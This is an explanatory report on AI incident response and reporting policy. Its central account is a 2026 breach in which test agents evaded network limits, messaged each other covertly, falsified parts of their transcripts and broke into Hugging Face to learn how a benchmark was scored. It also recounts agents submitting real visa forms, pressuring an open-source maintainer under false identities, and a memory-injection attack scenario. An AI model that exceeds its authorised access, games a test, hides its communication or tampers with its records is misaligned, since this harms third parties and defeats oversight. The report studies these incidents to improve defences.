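ANCHOR-CI lacks the legal protection companies valued most in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that executives had counted on this protection to speak candidly about their weaknesses. Before ANCHOR-CI launched, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that the protection was critical to open discussion, CyberScoop reported.

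This gap would matter to AI developers that wanted to plan together. The 2015 Act covers a developer that sends another the text of an attack, but it probably does not cover competitors discussing when each should withdraw a model or refuse a type of customer. Such an agreement could make releases safer, but it also resembles the joint limits on supply that antitrust law exists to prevent.

### Would a jailbreak count?

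The Act's protections apply only to information that fits its definitions. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. This excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a way of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability or the harm an incident has caused.

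Congress wrote these definitions in 2015, before people were jailbreaking chatbots. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* confirms that the February extension left them unchanged. The answers below are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

| Subject of the report | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | A stranger could steal a company's data |
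| GTG-1002's accounts and prompts | Yes | Hackers used them to break into other organisations |
| A jailbreak that produces working malware | Arguably | The safeguard protects other people's systems |
| An agent that deletes backups without instructions | Arguably | Data is lost, but there may be no "unauthorised effort" |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Probably not | The danger is to people, with no harm to a system or its data |
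| A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose | No | No attacker, and no harm to a system or its data |

For malware, the argument depends on what counts as a security control. Under the Act, these are controls that protect an information system from unauthorised harm, such as a password check on a server. Claude Fable 5's cyber filter stops the model from helping someone attack a third party, so a lawyer could call it a control that protects everyone else's systems. Another lawyer could reply that the user has only obtained a forbidden answer from a working product and broken its terms of service. The first reading seems stronger when the jailbreak produces code that can exploit a real flaw, because that code enables exactly the kind of attack the Act describes.

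An agent raises the different problem of authorisation. The operator gave it valid credentials, so its access was allowed even if its action was not. The word "effort" in the definition also suggests that somebody was trying to do harm, but the definition starts from an action and does not require the actor to be a person. The case is much easier if the agent breaks into somebody else's system, as OpenAI's agents under test did in July 2026, because the owner of that system never authorised anything. A company could also describe the weakness that let the agent past its limits, because the Act's definition of a security vulnerability covers flaws in procedures as well as in software.

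These distinctions give developers the weakest legal protection when they share information about the most dangerous jailbreaks. Two developers that compare techniques for getting biological weapons advice out of their models would probably have to rely on their own contracts and ordinary antitrust law. SAFE, an industry proposal for confidential incident reports, would face the same problem.

The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity purposes, but the definition would not by itself change what counts as a threat. To change that, Congress would have to add two kinds of information to the list of indicators: techniques that defeat a model's safeguards against serious physical harm, and actions an agent takes outside its operator's limits. Both additions would let government agencies obtain more of what people type into chatbots, which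 would make Paul's free speech objections harder to settle.

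## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and delays in notification

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, running with reduced safeguards. The case matters for released models because Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, could see that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A business attacked by a released agent could face the same problem.

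The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents got around the limits on their internet access and went to Hugging Face for information that would help them pass.

### Two investigations of one breach

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July. It published a full technical report on 26 August, and outside investigators published a separate one the same day.

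| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents enter its production systems; its security team cuts off their network access | The tests continue |
| 16 July | Announces a breach by an unidentified AI agent | Learns of the breach from the announcement |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Continues its investigation | A monitoring alert leads staff to stop the tests |
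| 20 July | Confirms that OpenAI's evidence matches its own | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Announces its part |
| 27–28 July | Publishes a detailed timeline | Adds that the agents also used accounts on other services |
| 26 August | – | Publishes its technical report |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

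### How Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion

Hugging Face discovered the breach when the language model it uses to sort security alerts connected several of them, but this happened late. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, several security tools had raised signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together in time. The agents also got in on a weekend, on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably on Monday, about two days after it began. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

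Hugging Face could respond without needing to know who the attacker was, and its containment measures would have been familiar to any SOC. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the incident to law enforcement, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI began to do so on the evening of 19 July (UTC), six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. In the meantime, agents in the tests had been attacking OpenAI's own research network.

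To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to give a language model thousands of real attack commands, but the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse them, a problem few response plans would have anticipated. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic had added a stricter cyber filter to Fable at the start of that month, which may have made refusals more likely. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. It finished the analysis in hours, when this would normally have taken days, and did so without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

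The analysis mattered because the agents had disguised their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out the encoding. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, which is sensible for any SOC that expects to investigate agents. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, but this solves the problem only for Hugging Face.

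### How OpenAI traced the agents

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of internal credentials led OpenAI to start an investigation. At first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. The agents had set off the alert by attacking OpenAI's research network, separately from their attack on Hugging Face. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

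On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, then reported that its investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned that it was responsible by trying to help the victim.

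Each company had evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face had records of what the agents did, both in its own system logs and in some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which were better evidence of why they did it. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. The outside investigators later read the transcripts and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many already had an answer and feared that the scorer would reject it.

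The two companies might have made the connection three days earlier. Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from the attack logs by 16 July, but its announcement did not include them. If those indicators already included the name of OpenAI's server, and Hugging Face had sent them in confidence to the main AI developers, OpenAI could have searched its systems for them on 17 July. An ISAC that included AI developers would have been the natural way to share them, because without one Hugging Face would have had to guess which companies to ask.

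### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The agents were supposed to work separately.
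- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the shared server had failed, responders discovered that somebody had taken control of it. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version and blocked the route the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

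Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may be why the June alert did not seem urgent. The July response was fast and technically competent, but the responders treated the problem as a flaw in a server. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages.

OpenAI's explanation is that the people who led the July response did not have the same information as those who had seen the earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the response leaders did not know about the message system or why it mattered. The technical report adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models now have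 so many abilities that it is possible to lose track of one.

The first part of this explanation is convincing, and it resembles the GPT-4o case, where some staff sensed a problem but could not block the launch. But it does not fully account for 27 June, when the responders themselves knew that agents were communicating and using the server to reach other parts of the network, and still let the test continue. More information would not have helped them without a rule for when to stop it.

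OpenAI is now writing such rules. It plans to list the behaviours that staff must report upwards, grade them by severity, and decide in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify the people affected. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This gives some reassurance about released models, but it is OpenAI's own assessment, and the agents in this test ran without those safeguards.

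### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

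The three investigators had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They initially had only about 285 of the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the rest after they pointed out the gaps. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message system and about 700 had joined the attack.

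There were important limits on what they could examine:

| Subject | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|
| The agents' messages and reasoning | Read almost all of the relevant records |
| The research prototype | Study its transcripts, but not question the model |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Request data, but not search the systems directly |
| Events in training, and the attack on OpenAI's own network | Nothing, because these were outside the agreed scope |
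| OpenAI's safeguards and its response | Nothing, for the same reason |
| The published report | Write their own conclusions, subject to OpenAI's right to remove non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also disclose a non-financial conflict of interest. They wanted other developers to invite investigators in future, and this affected some of their wording.

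The evidence had weaknesses. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out more successful tampering. The transcripts were too long for people to read them all, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face's logs are a useful check because the company whose system receives a command can record it independently of the agent that sent it.

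The most serious limit on the question of delay is that the investigators did not examine why OpenAI let the tests continue in June or why it took until 20 July to identify its agents. The security company CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. On these points, the public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

### Three slower cases

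OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Three other incidents, which also involved models in training or under evaluation, took much longer to become known.

On 18 July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

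TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* compares these three delays but does not divide the Medicare and Gemini delays into stages. It is an opinion article by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company.

| Case | Event | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 9 days, to 20 July | Same day | 1 day, to 21 July |
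| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 72 days, to late September | Up to about 11 days, to early October | About a week at most, by 9 October |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Part of the 84 days to notification | Part of the same 84 days, to 10 September | Not given |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Part of about four months to confirmation | Not given | Confirmed in September |

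The first row uses the date when OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier.

In the Philadelphia case, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. A rule requiring developers to report an incident within three days of discovering it would have shortened the delay by about a week at best. Anthropic would have had to detect the tip sooner to shorten it further.

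The same figures cannot show who was at fault in the Medicare case. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, its monitoring was poor but it reported quickly. If it knew in June, its monitoring worked but it kept silent for almost three months. Google's four months are even harder to interpret, because Google may have told the three companies before confirming the incident.

Hugging Face's breach was discovered sooner partly because the company had a security team looking for intruders. A police force has no comparable way to detect that a false tip came from a machine, since people send false tips too, so the developer may be the only one able to discover what happened. In July, Anthropic searched the stored records of its cybersecurity tests for actions against real systems, but that search may not have covered the test that produced the police tip.

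Late detection also lets an incident happen again. Hoefer describes a test in which another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. Nobody processed them, but if Anthropic had noticed the first ones in May, it could have prevented the rest.

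The companies have explained the causes of these incidents more fully than the delays. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on faults in the software that runs its tests and on operational mistakes. In some tests, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. TechRadar gives no explanation from OpenAI for its 84-day delay or from Google for its four-month delay.

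Evidence can be lost during a long delay. The same article points out that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. With that limit, the Australian government would have had six days left to save records from 18 June. A company that Gemini breached in May, and that first heard of it in September, might have had no logs left. It could not then have checked the developer's account against its own records, or found out whether the agent had left anything behind.

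### Steps that nobody owned

Security staff at both Hugging Face and OpenAI did work typical of a security operations centre. Most of the problems arose when one organisation had to act on behalf of another, or when a security team had to judge a model's behaviour.

| Step | Who did it in July | Who would ordinarily do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and stop the intrusion | Hugging Face's security team | The victim's SOC |
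| Repair the shared server software | Its maker, JFrog | The vendor's PSIRT |
| Recognise that agents had left the test | OpenAI's responders, after earlier warnings | The developer's SOC, if model behaviour is part of its job |
| Decide to stop the test | OpenAI's responders, on 19 July | No clear owner |
| Connect the two investigations | The two companies, by chance | An ISAC or a coordinating CERT |
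| Find and tell other affected services | OpenAI | No clear owner; a coordinating CERT could help |
| Warn other possible targets | Hugging Face, in a public post | An ISAC |
| Investigate the agents' behaviour independently | METR and Redwood, by invitation | No clear owner |

The repair of the server software shows how much an established procedure helps. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of the server, and it reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. Software companies have known for decades how to report a flaw to a vendor, but OpenAI had no equally familiar procedure for asking whether its agents had harmed anyone else.

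Finding the other victims took longer. On 28 July, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and that it was still notifying service owners. According to Forlini, Reuters had by then named one of the companies involved, Modal. Hugging Face later corrected its report to say that Modal's systems were secure and that the agents had exploited an application run by a Modal customer. A coordinating CERT could have helped to identify and notify the affected parties in private, since CERT/CC already contacts many companies about a single problem.

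Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The worm led to the first CERT because no organisation could handle it alone, and the same reasoning supports giving a coordinator a role here. But a coordinator cannot pass on a warning that the developer has not sent. Each developer therefore needs a named person who must contact the owners of outside systems as soon as there is credible evidence that an agent has touched those systems, whether or not the law requires a report. SAFE, the industry's proposed scheme for confidential reports, would not replace this direct contact.

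The events of 20 July suggest that a developer should not wait for certainty before contacting a possible victim. OpenAI did not know that it had attacked Hugging Face when it got in touch about the credentials, and it found out because Hugging Face answered. A developer may need time to establish the facts, and some early warnings will turn out to be wrong. But a tentative warning only requires the recipient to search its logs, which is worth doing if they are about to expire.

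Responsibility for independent investigation is harder to assign. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. OpenAI set a useful precedent by inviting investigators, but the questions they agreed on with the company left out OpenAI's own response. Future investigations should cover the developer's response, because the victim needs to know why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

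## SAFE, an industry proposal for confidential incident reports

Three weeks after AI agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face joined Cisco, CrowdStrike, the chip maker Nvidia and the software company Red Hat in proposing the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a permanent way to learn from such incidents. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI agents attacking, or nearly attacking, other organisations' systems, look for recurring causes, and recommend safeguards. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the companies' draft for comment on 4 August 2026.

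All five companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched a week earlier. It already had more than 120 members. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying he created the alliance because "closed AI blocked essential forensics" at Hugging Face. He was referring to the commercial models that had refused to analyse the attack.

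### What members would report

SAFE is open to AI developers, deployers, business customers, security researchers, infrastructure operators, and suppliers of cloud computing, tools and tests (Campus Technology, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026). Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers" (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*).

Members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system:

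- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and members would have to report even if they believed the target was a simulation. This would cover the cases in which Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems during tests. It would probably also cover a campaign like GTG-1002, since the wording applies whether or not a hacker was directing the agent.

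The third trigger depends on what the operator suspects. This gives operators a good incentive to stop an agent at the first doubt, because they then have nothing to report under this trigger. But an operator that avoids recording its doubts could also claim to have nothing to report.

Most malfunctions fall outside the list, so the pharmacist who noticed chatbots recommending a dangerous dose would still need something like FLARE-AI.

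After an incident, a member would have to preserve the evidence, which could include the prompts, the agent's actions, the credentials it used, the versions of the model and its safeguards, any human approvals and a full timeline. Companies now rarely publish such detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's review of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the root cause.

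According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance would analyse the reports itself and notify the affected parties. Reviewers would look at the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring and the people in charge. They would also ask whether a supplier had removed a protection the operator relied on, as happened in some of Anthropic's tests.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for other organisations to reuse. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is unclear.

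### The deadlines, applied to one agent

Suppose SAFE were in force and Larch, a wholesaler of medical supplies, had joined. Larch uses an agent to compare its suppliers' prices. On Thursday 24 September 2026, one supplier's price page fails to load. The agent finds an old password in Larch's email archive, logs in to the supplier's live order system, and downloads a price list and the names and phone numbers of 3,000 of the supplier's customers. Nobody told it to do this. Larch's SOC discovers the login a week later, on Thursday 1 October.

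If every period runs from discovery, the draft gives Larch these deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | What Larch has to do |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 1 October | Tell the supplier which account the agent used |
| 72 hours | Sunday 4 October | Tell customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Wednesday 7 October | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | 31 October | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
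| 90 days | 30 December | Give an update on the repairs |

Accounts of the draft differ only slightly on this timetable. Axios says members would notify affected organisations "as soon as possible", while TinyFish's newsletter article *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* says "immediately". Axios does not mention the 72-hour rule, but Cybersecurity Dive confirms it and also reports that the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could use that condition to postpone publication for a long time.

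The 72-hour rule works badly here. Larch's own customers are unaffected, and the people whose details leaked are customers of the supplier, which may not belong to SAFE. Larch has no relationship with those people and might reasonably leave the supplier to tell them. The first deadline matters most because the supplier cannot warn anyone until Larch warns it.

Larch would also struggle to write a complete report in four business days. It knows what it asked the agent to do and which mailbox the agent could read. The model's developer knows which safeguards were running, and a cloud company may hold the records of the agent's connections. The draft invites all three to join, but a report from Larch alone might be little more than an outline.

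The report could still be useful. If two other members described agents that had picked up old passwords from shared folders, SAFE could conclude that companies were letting agents read credentials the agents did not need. A list of permitted targets that included the price page but not the order system would have stopped Larch's agent. The other members could check their own lists the same day.

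The deadlines do not shorten the week between the login and its discovery, but Larch would still publish 37 days after the agent's first action. The median in Manifold's review was 70 days from the same point, excluding undisclosed incidents.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since the 1970s. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported to ASRS. He was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of a message from air traffic control. He thought he had permission to enter the restricted airspace around a busy airport, but the controller had told him to stay out, and he clipped a corner of it. No harm resulted, but he reported the incident because the same confusion could cause a collision on another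 day.

He also had good reason to think that an honest report would not hurt him. It went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to his employer or the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation.

TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) gives the terms of that immunity. The FAA waives the penalty if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. NASA removes the identifying details and sends the pilot a slip as proof of filing. The system has received more than a million reports and, according to TinyFish, has never exposed a reporter's identity.

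| | ASRS | SAFE as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots and controllers | Mainly organisations |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, a public body outside the industry | The alliance |
| Identity | NASA removes it | A principle, with no working method yet |
| Penalties | The FAA waives some | No waiver |
| Who can read the lessons | Anyone, through a public database and bulletins | Members, and the public "where appropriate" |

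Who can report may matter as much as immunity. A pilot can report without asking the airline, but SAFE is built around companies, whose managers and lawyers would decide what to send. An OpenAI engineer worried about the agents' messages in June 2026 would have had no obvious way to use SAFE.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from many of them. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a description of a model's abilities and safeguards may identify its maker even after SAFE deletes the name. A member that then publishes its own report within 30 days gives up its anonymity.

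Nvidia has also compared SAFE to aviation's use of flight recorders. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, is like a flight recorder because it records everything the agent does. In aviation, flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who can demand them by law, while ASRS depends on what people choose to write. SAFE asks companies for both frank reports like those pilots send to ASRS and evidence as detailed as a flight recorder's.

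### The missing legal protection

That evidence could be used against the company that preserved it. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the same records in court. Larch's supplier, for example, might want the file Larch had prepared for SAFE. The 2015 law on sharing threat information would protect some reports, but its future is uncertain and it does not cover every kind of AI incident.

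Axios confirms that SAFE has no formal safe harbour and says the alliance is counting on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence that companies will report incidents, since they can support a draft before they have anything embarrassing to report.

Members could promise not to sue each other over what they learn from a report, but that promise would not bind a regulator or a victim outside the scheme. Only public authorities can offer the kind of protection the FAA offers pilots, and the draft gives those authorities no control over SAFE.

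They may also be reluctant to offer it. Justin Philip Flores, a commenter on Accascina's article, thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to give AI companies immunity after that summer's incidents. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane where it should not be, whereas nobody can watch AI developers in the same way. This further weakens the comparison with aviation, because a company that expects nobody to notice its agent's mistake gains very little from a waiver, unlike a pilot who has probably appeared on radar.

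Aviation's exceptions suggest a reasonable compromise: protect companies that report near misses, but firmly require them to report real breaches. This would be easier to defend than protection for everything. The FAA's waiver excludes accidents, so it mostly covers events in which nobody was hurt. Larch's supplier has lost its customers' data, and immunity for Larch would harm the supplier. If the agent had tried the old password and failed, a waiver would do the supplier almost no harm and might persuade Larch to report the attempt.

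*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting to give a more accurate picture of harm. SAFE alone would mostly provide voluntary reporting. It avoids blame and enforcement, so a member that did not report an incident would mainly risk its reputation, and only if the omission were discovered.

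### What near misses can show

Supporters expect near misses to be SAFE's most valuable material. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that an agent "that probes a boundary and fails never gets published", but that other organisations with similar agents need to know about it (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

A British test in July 2026 gives an example, though the agents had some of their safeguards off and were not released products. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. Other maintainers could still learn from the attempt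 that several people urging them to accept a change might all be one agent.

Near misses also show sooner whether a safeguard works, because they are more common than breaches. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 tasks a month, try to exceed their permissions in one task out of 1,000, and succeed in one attempt out of 100. The company has about 100 attempts a month but only one breach. If a new safeguard halves the number of attempts, the fall from 100 to 50 is obvious after a month. It would take about two years to establish with any confidence that breaches had fallen from one a month to one every two months. Twenty such companies could detect the same change in about five weeks by pooling their breach records, which is a good argument for any kind of exchange.

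This reasoning assumes that companies count every attempt, but SAFE would receive only the reports members chose to send. A rise in reports could therefore mean that agents were behaving worse or that members were becoming more honest. The final text also needs a clear threshold for near misses. If each of 120 members reported 100 attempts a month, SAFE would have 12,000 reports a month to read, and the largest developers are already struggling with tens of thousands of their own events.

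### Absent developers and interested vendors

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, have not joined the alliance. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* listed Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral as members in September, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. SAFE could still learn about their models from deployers and victims, though these reporters could not explain why a model acted as it did.

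OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to object to the Linux Foundation itself. In June both joined Akrites, a project for repairing flaws in open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The alliance's wider aims may be a greater obstacle. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI", but both companies keep the weights of their best models private. They may hesitate to send reports of their worst failures to a group that campaigns against that practice.

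Several members also sell or promote security tools. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes what they released alongside the draft, including Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can reach. If SAFE recommended such restrictions, Nvidia would already have a product that provides them. The recommendation might be right, since tighter limits would have stopped Larch's agent. But SAFE should publish the evidence for each recommendation and describe the safeguard without naming a product. Under the draft, no single vendor should control the findings.

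On 2 September the alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, which promised neutral governance. The move reduces Nvidia's influence, but it does not give SAFE an independent equivalent of NASA, because the foundation was one of the alliance's first partners. Accascina noticed that the draft had no role for an international public institution. He wants such institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He would also make the lessons public by default and not let the company involved decide alone what stays secret.

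After the move, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. In November 2026 Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the information sharing he was used to in the rest of IT was "just not there" for rogue agents.

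## Rewriting the incident handling guides for AI

SAFE would spread lessons after an incident, but responders also need to know what to do in the first hour. NIST took the detailed instructions out of its general guide in April 2025, and several bodies have since written new ones for AI. Some are for companies that deploy models, while the US government's ten practices of October 2026 are mainly for developers that train and test agents.

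### A playbook for planted memories

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework covers chatbots, systems that look up documents before they answer, and agents. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, published a guide to generative AI incidents the same year.

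CoSAI includes six sample playbooks, each listing the steps for responding to one type of attack. One covers memory injection, in which an attacker plants a false record in an agent's long-term memory and the agent later acts on it while serving someone else.

Suppose Rowan, a firm that delivers medicines to care homes, has an agent that takes orders and books couriers. The agent saves notes on how it dealt with past requests and looks them up when a similar request arrives. An attacker with an ordinary customer account chats with the agent until it saves a note that one care home's deliveries now go to a new address. A week later, the care home places an order. The agent finds the note and sends the medicines to the attacker.

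Rowan's staff and software would follow these steps:

1. Software checks each new note for signs of tampering, such as a shift in meaning, near-duplicates, or reasoning that leads from an ordinary request to an unrelated action.
2. If a note looks suspicious, Rowan blocks the agent's access to that part of its memory and takes the current session away from customers.
3. The response team receives an alert with a copy of the memory, the logs and the questions the attacker seems to have asked.
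4. Analysts compare the note with earlier harmless ones to confirm that somebody planted it.
5. They delete or relabel the note. If it has changed how the agent plans its work, they reset or retrain the agent.
6. They record the incident, so that colleagues can improve the checks in step 1.

CoSAI's sample table of roles gives an incident commander the final say on declaring an incident and taking the model offline. AI engineers do the work in both cases and lead the technical investigation. Lawyers advise on taking the model offline and are accountable for public statements, which communications staff write. The SOC has no column in this table, although a separate table makes it responsible for carrying out the playbook's steps. Rowan would need to decide beforehand whether the night-shift analyst may quarantine the agent or has to wake the commander.

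The quarantine comes before anyone has confirmed the attack. That order makes sense for Rowan because a false alarm causes a short interruption, while a missed attack leaves a care home without its medicines. A company whose agent runs something more urgent might choose to confirm the attack first.

For a system with memory, CoSAI's playbook usually calls for responders to contain the incident by resetting the memory, isolating sessions and purging the conversation history. This would also destroy evidence of what the attacker did, so CoSAI tells responders elsewhere in the framework to make forensic copies first. Rowan would also want a log of every note the agent saved, with the time and the account involved. CoSAI's list of essential log fields includes prompts, answers, retrieved documents and tool calls, but has no separate field for writing to memory.

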